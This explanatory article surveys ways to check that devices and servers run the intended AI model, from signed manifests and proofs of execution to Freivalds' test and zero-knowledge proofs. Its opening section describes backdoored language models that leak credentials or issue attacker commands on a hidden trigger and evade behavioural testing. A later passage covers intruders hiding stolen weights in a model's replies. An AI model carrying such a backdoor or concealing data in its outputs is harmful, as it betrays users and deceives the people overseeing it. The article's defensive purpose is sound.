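Recent experiments show that a backdoor may have little effect on a model's ordinary behaviour. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide one in a public language model with 7 billion weights. When the model worked as a coding assistant and its input contained the trigger, it leaked the credentials of the project it was working on.

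*BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor in a newer kind of language model that looks up learned values in large memory tables. The attack changes only those tables. In a controlled test, the backdoor activated on 96.6% of inputs containing the trigger and 0.1% of similar inputs without it, while accuracy on ordinary inputs remained at 99.6%. A check that hashes only the model's main weights would miss this change, so the manifest has to cover every file.

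Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) announced a technique in November that needs even smaller changes. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons (small computing units) in one layer of a language model with 8 billion weights. The altered model issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test runs with the trigger and in none of the runs without it. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

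The trigger in that research can be as ordinary as a date in 2027, which a tester in 2026 might never enter. Searching for triggers at random is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word triggers, and trying them all at a million a day would take about 340,000 years. A tester who gets 10,000 good answers learns that bad answers are rare on inputs like those tested, but the attacker chooses a trigger unlike those inputs.

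Examining a model's weights works better than asking the model questions. Zeng and colleagues tested defences built by AI agents. Without the original weights for comparison, these defences flagged 91.4% of the altered models and 9.7% of the unaltered ones. At those rates, a scan of 10,000 models, 10 of which have a backdoor, would flag about 9 of the 10 along with about 970 harmless models. This is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it is not enough to establish whether any one of them has a backdoor. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, says that catching experimental changes doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it.

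A company that has the original weights can compare them with the copy. If the hashes match, the copy is unaltered. If someone has fine-tuned the copy, the company can look at how the changes are spread. Fine-tuning usually alters many weights slightly, while the planted neurons in Microsoft's experiments involved large changes to a few. The company needs a signed copy of the original from the developer, because the comparison is unreliable if the original has also been altered.

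A signature shows that the holder of the developer's key approved the file, but an attacker who broke into the developer's systems could have altered the model before anyone signed it. A model may also behave badly without any tampering, so companies still need behavioural tests. Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that NVIDIA released on December 1, includes such tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

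### A reseller replaces the model

Suppose a reseller buys 500 phones, replaces the provider's model on all of them, and sells them as new. If the reseller changes only the model file, the provider's app hashes the file, finds that its hash doesn't match the signed manifest, and refuses to load it. The app can then download a genuine copy.

A more careful reseller also replaces the app with an imitation that skips the check. Android's attestation evidence would identify the wrong app, but the imitation need not request evidence or contact the provider's server. The provider's only sign is that 500 phones never request a model key, and it may not know that anyone sold them. The buyer is more likely to notice, because the genuine app will not install over an imitation with the same internal name. Android rejects an update signed with a different key. The provider can help by telling customers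 to install the app from the official store.

If the phone maker cooperates, the protected part of the phone could check the preinstalled model. To remove this check, the reseller would have to unlock the bootloader, which normally makes an Android phone show a warning at start-up.

Random checks are much more likely to catch an altered model across a batch of phones than on a single phone. Suppose the reseller alters one of the model's 28 layers in a way that the check can recognise, and each phone examines 2 layers every 100 tokens. One phone has a 48% chance of missing the change during a 1,000-token conversation, but the chance that ten phones all miss it is about 0.06%. The provider benefits only if the phones report failures to its server. When a check fails, AttestLLM raises an alert and resets the device, which the buyer might mistake for a fault in the phone.

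A phone can have an outdated model even if nobody has deliberately rolled it back. If it spends a year in a warehouse, its model is still genuine, but both the model and the stored minimum version are a year old. The phone can't detect that a newer version exists until it contacts the provider. The server should therefore send the current minimum version along with the model key, and the app should request both again at regular intervals.

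## Checking that a result came from the intended model

A phone can hold a genuine, up-to-date model and still send a result that the model never produced. To pass an age check, for example, a teenager could send "adult" without running any model, or resend a recorded answer from an older cousin's genuine check. The teenager could run a more lenient model, or run the real one on another machine whose software they control. They could also feed the app a prepared picture instead of the camera image, without altering the phone or the model.

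Having the phone sign each answer doesn't stop all forgeries. A key that signs whatever the app gives it will also sign an invented answer, so the signature has to depend on what the device computed.

### Proof of execution

Remote attestation covers only the installed software, whereas a *proof of execution* also covers one particular run of a program and its output. Kiri and colleagues describe a typical exchange. The verifier sends a nonce as a challenge and names the program to run. The device runs the program while its root of trust monitors the run and aborts it if anything interferes. If the program finishes, the root of trust signs the challenge, the program, its starting point, the input and the output. The verifier accepts the output only if the signature is valid and these values match what it expected.

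An invented answer fails this check because the root of trust signs only after a complete run. A replayed answer contains an old challenge, an answer from another device has the wrong device's signature, and a different program or model doesn't match the expected one. A fake input is harder to exclude because the root of trust can't distinguish a face from a photograph. Having the signed program read the camera directly helps, because other software then can't substitute a picture.

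### VECODI, step by step

VECODI, the system by Kiri and colleagues, provides such proofs on microcontrollers with a small version of TrustZone. Their 76 KB image classifier is too large for the 64 KB of secure memory on their test board. They also wanted to keep the inference software out of the secure world, because a flaw in that software could expose the keys and update functions there.

The solution relies on the secure world's ability to lock and unlock memory while the device is running. The program stays in the normal world's memory, and the secure world unlocks that memory only while the program runs. The processor has a single core, so if nothing can interrupt the program, no other software can run and read the unlocked memory.

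*Provisioning* happens once, in the factory or through a verified update. The provider combines the camera driver, the inference software and the code that connects them into one program. The provider then encrypts the part of the model it wants to hide, which in the tests was the last three layers, and installs everything in ordinary storage. The secure world receives the decryption key, the provider's public key, and a hash of the program and the model.

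*Authorisation* follows when a customer asks to use the model. The provider signs a message containing the customer's public key, the installed program's identity and the number of permitted runs. The secure world checks the signature and stores these limits.

Before the first run, the secure world hashes the program and model again and stops if the hash has changed. It then locks the memory and decrypts the hidden layers. For each run, the customer sends a signed request containing the next counter value. If the request is valid and the customer has runs left, the secure world turns off *interrupts*, the signals that make a processor pause one task for another. It unlocks the memory and jumps to the program's fixed starting point. The program reads the camera, classifies the picture and returns control. The secure world then erases the program's working memory, locks the rest, records the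 new counter value and turns interrupts back on.

Finally, the secure world produces the proof:

proof = signature over (program, counter, model identifier, input settings, output, provider's public key)

The counter replaces the challenge, so the verifier has to know its current value, for instance by asking the provider. The input settings are public values, such as the camera configuration. The picture stays on the device, and the verifier doesn't need it. If the device restarts during a run, that run never reaches the signing step.

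One classification took 1,160.93 milliseconds without protection and 1,161.76 with it, an increase of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%. This excludes signing the result, which takes another 230 milliseconds, about a fifth of the running time. Kiri and colleagues leave it out because the unprotected version they compared against would also have to sign its results. That makes sense for comparing designs, but a provider that doesn't sign results today would add the full 231 milliseconds.

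VECODI needs 1,523 lines of code in the secure world, about 95.6% fewer than the 34,865 it would take to run the whole calculation there. Running less code there protects the device's other secrets from bugs in the inference software. It does less to ensure that the result is correct, because the device would still sign a faulty program's wrong answer. Kiri and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee the result if the provider's own program has a flaw.

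VECODI does not cover physical attacks, which include side channels, *fault injection* (for example, disturbing the power supply so that the processor skips an instruction) and changes to the hardware. Somebody who replaces the camera with a small computer that sends prepared pictures, or who holds a photograph in front of the lens, would therefore get valid proofs of false results.

The design also blocks all other work on the device for more than a second during each run. That is acceptable for a sensor that takes a reading every minute, but not for a machine that has to respond to an emergency stop button. Kiri and colleagues suggest a later version that would permit interrupts and include in its proof a hash of the table the processor uses to find the code for handling each one. They also suggest a signature that takes less computation because it is based on a shared secret key. But any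 verifier with that key could forge proofs, so the provider would probably have to do all the checking itself.

### Freivalds' test

VECODI runs its model on the main processor, but larger devices use a GPU, which a malicious operating system may control. A test that Freivalds published in 1977 lets a TEE check the GPU's matrix multiplications with far less arithmetic than repeating them would take.

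Suppose the TEE asks the GPU to multiply X by W, and the GPU returns Y. The TEE picks a random vector r and checks whether

Yr = X(Wr)

If Y is correct, the two sides are always equal. The TEE only has to multiply a matrix by a vector three times. Take

X = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], W = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], Y = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

and r = (1, 2). Then Wr = (17, 23) and X(Wr) = (63, 143). On the other side, Yr is also (63, 143), so the TEE accepts Y. If a dishonest GPU changes the 50 to 51, Yr becomes (63, 145) and the TEE rejects it.

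With r = (1, 0), the TEE would have missed the change, because the zero removes the second column of Y from the calculation. The TEE must therefore keep r secret from the GPU until the GPU has calculated Y. If the TEE draws each entry of r from a set S, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/|S| (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018, *Slalom*). With a million possible values, the chance is at most one in a million, and a second test with a new vector lowers that limit to one in a trillion.

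The test saves more computation as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, and the test takes 3n². If n is 4,096, that is about 69 billion multiplications compared with 50 million.

### Slalom

Slalom uses the test to run image classifiers on an untrusted GPU, with a TEE based on Intel's SGX. The GPU does the matrix multiplications. The TEE checks them and performs the small steps in between, which account for about 1.5% of the calculation in one classifier, VGG16.

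The weights don't change between runs, so the TEE can calculate Wr once and reuse it as long as r stays secret. For one row x of the input and the matching row y of the output, it then checks only that

y · r = x · (Wr)

With 4,096 numbers in each row, this takes 8,192 multiplications instead of the 16.8 million needed to calculate y. The TEE also doesn't need to keep W, which cut the memory VGG16 needs in the TEE from 550 MB to 36 MB. For a language model, the TEE would have to run the full test with a fresh r each time a multiplication combines two matrices that both depend on the input.

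Tramèr and Boneh report that Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as a TEE running the whole model. The GPU with no checks was at least 50 times as fast as the TEE, so checking removes much, but far from all, of the GPU's speed advantage. A version of Slalom that also hides the input from the GPU was 4 to 11 times as fast as the TEE.

With Slalom, the user of the result has to trust the TEE and its manufacturer, but not the GPU or its software. The GPU holds the weights in readable form, so Slalom suits a provider that wants reliable results from a customer's server and doesn't mind the customer seeing the model, for instance because the model is public.

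### Why honest chips disagree

Freivalds' test needs exact arithmetic, but most models use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The chip rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1000. Adding the two fours first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.

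A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of numbers, and GPU software groups them differently on different chips to gain speed, which can change the result. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the matrix circuits in successive generations of NVIDIA GPUs also round differently inside a single operation, and NVIDIA doesn't document how.

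These differences rarely change an image classifier's answer. They matter more for a language model, because each word it generates affects the words after it. If two candidate words have scores of 7.3012 and 7.3011, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply may then differ. A check that required an identical reply would therefore fail some devices that ran the intended model.

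Slalom avoids the problem by converting the model to whole numbers. It multiplies each weight and input by 256 and rounds, so 0.3137 becomes 80. It then calculates modulo a prime slightly below 2²⁴. The prime has to be larger than any number that arises, or a wrong result could pass, just as 15 and 1 count as the same number modulo 7. In the tests, the conversion reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

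Another solution is to use the same hardware on both sides. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for repeatable calculations, therefore requires a single GPU architecture. This is realistic for a provider with a few on-site servers, but not for one whose customers own dozens of kinds of phone.

*TAO* (2025) accepts small differences instead. It sets a tolerance for each type of operation, based on theoretical limits and on errors measured in practice. If their results differ by more than that, the device and the verifier narrow the dispute to a single operation, which takes little compute to recalculate. The tolerances have to be loose enough to avoid false alarms on unusual chips but tight enough to leave an attacker little room to make small changes.

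### Recomputing a sample of results

The provider owns the model, so it can also rerun it on the same input and compare the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a version of this check for data centres, designed to catch an intruder who smuggles out a model's weights by hiding them in the wording of the model's replies.

A separate trusted machine receives the prompt, the reply and the random seed. It processes the whole text at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as writing the reply word by word. For each word, it estimates how likely an honest server using that seed was to choose it. When two words have almost equal scores, rounding could produce either one, so the check treats both as plausible and flags words that rounding is unlikely to explain. For a language model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg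 and colleagues reduced the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of what would otherwise have been possible, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

They also cite a closely related test that needed only 300 tokens to distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. This sensitivity helps detect a compressed substitute, but the provider in the example ships a 4-bit model itself. It would have to recompute with that exact file, because using its 16-bit original would flag phones that ran the intended model.

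Recomputing every result would remove the main benefit of running the model on the device, so the provider would check a random sample. If 1% of a device's results are false and the provider recomputes 300 of them, the chance of finding at least one false result is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Recomputing a random sample of results works for a camera that produces thousands of them, but it works badly against a teenager who needs to forge only one age check. If the provider recomputes one check in a hundred, it will catch that forgery only 1% of the time. The device also has to send each result, with a hash of the input, before it learns which results the provider will check. Otherwise it could run the intended model only for those results.

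The larger drawback of recomputing is the loss of privacy, because the provider needs the actual input. An age-check company would have to collect selfies from some of its users, even though it runs the model on the phone to keep their faces there. Recomputing can confirm that a picture leads to the answer "adult", but not that the picture shows the person holding the phone.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

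Some methods check whether a result is plausible without recalculating it. In one of the two parts of *CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019), the model's owner trains a small network to predict from the input a short code summarising the correct output. The verifier compares this code with one calculated from the output the device returned and accepts a few differing bits, so small rounding differences shouldn't matter much.

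The other part changes the model's last layer. A model with 10 categories might get 100 output values. The owner secretly forms 30 overlapping groups of 10 values and trains the layer so that every group gives the right answer by itself. If an attacker who doesn't know the groups raises a few values to change the answer, the groups disagree.

The code check uses about 1% as many calculations as AlexNet, an image classifier. The measure of detection was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen forged result looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. It was 0.95 to 0.99 for random or altered outputs, but only 0.87 to 0.88 for replayed ones. A replayed output is genuine for some other picture, so the groups all agree and only the code can reveal the mismatch. Replay is the obvious forgery for a phone's owner, who can run the real model on any picture. The verifier also has to see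 the input, which rules out private uses. The tests involved only small classifiers.

*A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation of Machine Learning-as-a-Service Inference* (Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues, 2024) presents Fides, a system designed for servers near the user. Fides runs a second model in the TEE, a small one trained to imitate the main model. The user's device receives the probabilities from both models and uses a small neural network to judge whether the difference between them looks natural. The network has to learn two patterns, because a forged answer increases the difference if the models normally agree on a picture and tends to reduce it if they normally disagree.

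Fides detected attacks with up to 98% accuracy and ran 4.8 to 26.4 times as fast as Slalom. Honest results became harder to separate from forged ones as the number of categories grew. Kumar and colleagues also tested forgeries that switch the predicted category. Rounding hardly matters because the two models already differ by much more than rounding errors, so false alarms come from the small model's mistakes. If Fides wrongly flagged 2% of honest results and one result in 1,000 were forged, it would flag about 20 honest results for every forged one. A verifier relying on Fides has to trust the TEE and assume that attackers haven't learned how the checker behaves.

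*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks part of the calculation instead. The device records the value of every neuron, which is a weighted sum of its inputs passed through a simple function. It arranges hashes of these values in a *Merkle tree*, where each higher hash is computed from the two below it. The top hash fixes all the values, so the device can later reveal a few of them and prove that it has not changed them.

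The verifier picks one output neuron at random and asks for its value and the values of the neurons that feed into it. It checks that they satisfy

value of neuron = φ(sum of weight × value of each incoming neuron)

where φ is the simple function. It then picks one of the incoming neurons and repeats the step until it reaches the input. Following a whole path matters because two different models often differ noticeably only in their later layers, so a single random neuron could look correct.

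Producing this evidence takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof. But the guarantee covers only models that behave substantially differently from the intended one, so a careful backdoor could go undetected. The researchers tried several ways to forge the recorded values and failed, but this doesn't prove that a better forgery is impossible. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights and values, so frequent checks could leak a secret model. In another version, two servers calculate the same result and the verifier finds the first step on which they disagree, which works only if at least one server is honest.

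### Certificates signed by protected servers

An on-site server with a TEE large enough for the whole model can sign a certificate for each result. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describes two such systems. Laminator runs classifiers in Intel SGX and signs hashes of the model, the question and the answer. Its successor, PAL*M, uses Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU to handle language models. PAL*M's certificate for a chat also covers the earlier conversation, the settings and the GPU's own attestation evidence. Without that evidence, the processor might pass the work to an unprotected GPU that returns whatever the attacker wants.

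Anyone can check a certificate later without seeing the question. The verifier compares the model hash with the provider's published one and, if it knows the question and answer, compares their hashes too. It doesn't rerun the model, so rounding differences between chips cause no false alarms.

Standard tests took at most 0.35% longer with certificates for Laminator's classifiers and 0.12% to 10.11% longer for the language models, which had up to 8 billion weights. The higher figures came from tests whose data stayed on disk, where an attacker could alter it between the check and its use.

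A verifier has to trust Intel, NVIDIA and the secrecy of the keys in their chips. Attacks such as TEE.fail make a certificate much less convincing if someone who profits from a false result has physical access to the server.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust a chip maker. It shows the verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here, the statement is that a particular model produced a given output from a given input, and the secrets are the model's weights.

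The prover first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then writes the calculation as a long list of equations between whole numbers and proves that all of them hold. For matrix multiplications, many systems use *sumcheck*, which resembles Freivalds' test. In a product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each entry is a sum of 4,096, or 2¹², terms. Sumcheck verifies such a sum in 12 rounds. In each round, a random challenge halves the number of remaining terms, and a false total has almost no chance of passing every round. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

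The proof takes a lot of computation because it has to account for every intermediate number. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) estimates about 600 billion of them for a 16,384-token text and a model with 32 billion weights. The table converts published times into tokens per second. The measurements used different settings, so only large differences mean much.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Size of proof |
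|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | one data-centre GPU | 2.6 | under 200 kB |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | server processor | 2.9 | not listed |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | one workstation-class GPU | 44 | 135 MiB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | one data-centre GPU | 53 | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active per token | one data-centre GPU | about 110 | 19 MB |

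The figures for zkLLM, DeepProve and Attestable come from a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic and its collaborators released in November, come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

Proof times have fallen quickly. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would take about 9 seconds. Even so, producing a proof takes far longer than producing the answer. Solberg measured 41 to 50 times as long for Sable, at a cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. FlashProve needed 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software. Checking a proof needs no GPU and takes about 19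 seconds on one processor core for Sable and 21 for FlashProve.

Rounding causes more trouble here than the computation needed for a proof. Sable and FlashProve both prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, and an ordinary floating-point reply usually doesn't match it. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's researchers examined 192 such replies and none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An exact check would have rejected all 192, although nobody had replaced the model.

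The device therefore has to run the whole-number version for its users too, which may lower the quality of the answers. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5, that version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. FlashProve is also limited to texts of at most 1,024 tokens, and its default check covers only one generated token per request. A passing proof of a short stretch of text may therefore give little evidence about the rest of a long reply.

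In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove ordinary floating-point replies directly. In a calibration on five models, the system wrongly rejected none of 3.8 million pieces of calculation. However, proving a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion weights still took 450 seconds on a GPU. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only randomly chosen layers, for models of up to 70 billion weights. As with AttestLLM's random checks, an attacker who changes a single layer has a good chance of escaping detection.

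None of this is practical on a phone yet. If a phone takes 10 seconds to answer, a proof at Sable's rate would take seven or eight minutes, and Sable also uses 100 GiB of ordinary memory and 37 GiB of GPU memory. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for GPT-2, a much smaller model, took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads for only 16 tokens. Phones can handle small proofs, though. *FibRace* (2025) tested more than 1,400 kinds of phone and tablet and found that proofs of small programs unrelated to AI took under 5 seconds on average, but devices with less than 3 GB of memory failed. *ZK-APEX* (2025) reports that proving a change to one of the 12 blocks of an image model took a few hours on an iPhone 14 Pro Max.

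A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights only from the verifier. The device that produces the proof needs them in readable form, so the proof doesn't stop the device's owner from copying them. Sable's proofs don't hide the weights even from the verifier, who could reconstruct them after about 19,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are public. No proof of the calculation shows where the picture came from unless the camera signs its pictures.

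The verifier still has to trust that the commitment belongs to the right model and that the checking software is correct. FlashProve proves the security of its method with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but doesn't guarantee that its fast checking program matches the method exactly. The fast program did agree with the slower, formally verified one on every test proof.

### Choosing a method for each device

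Phones are the hardest case, and VECODI's method doesn't transfer to them easily because a phone has several processor cores and can't stop everything else for the 10 seconds needed to produce a result. A system that runs the whole model in the phone's TEE could sign the result there, but only the manufacturer can install such a system. For now, the provider's app can sign each result with a key in the phone's secure hardware after the phone passes the device check. The signature is good evidence that the provider's app sent the result, but everything between the camera and the signature still depends on the operating system.

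| Device | Method that fits best | Who or what the verifier must trust | Cost | Forgery that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller with TrustZone | proof of execution, as in VECODI | chip, secure-world code, provider's program | 231 ms per result on the test board | a photograph in front of the camera, or altered hardware |
| Phone | result signed by the app after a device check, with a recomputed sample if users agree to share inputs | phone maker, operating system, app | one signature, plus a second run for each sampled result | false results from malware that controls the operating system |
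| On-site server with protected processor and GPU | inference certificate | makers of both chips, and the secrecy of their keys | up to about 10% more time | a certificate signed with a stolen key |
| On-site server with a TEE and an ordinary GPU | Freivalds' test, as in Slalom | maker of the TEE | much of the GPU's speed advantage | false input, or results signed with a stolen TEE key |
| Server whose results must convince people who distrust its owner and the chip makers | zero-knowledge proof | commitment and checking software | 41 to 94 times the computing time | false input |
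| Device that runs a small classifier and can share its inputs | CheckNet | whoever holds the secret codes and groups | about 1% more calculation, done by the verifier | some replayed results |
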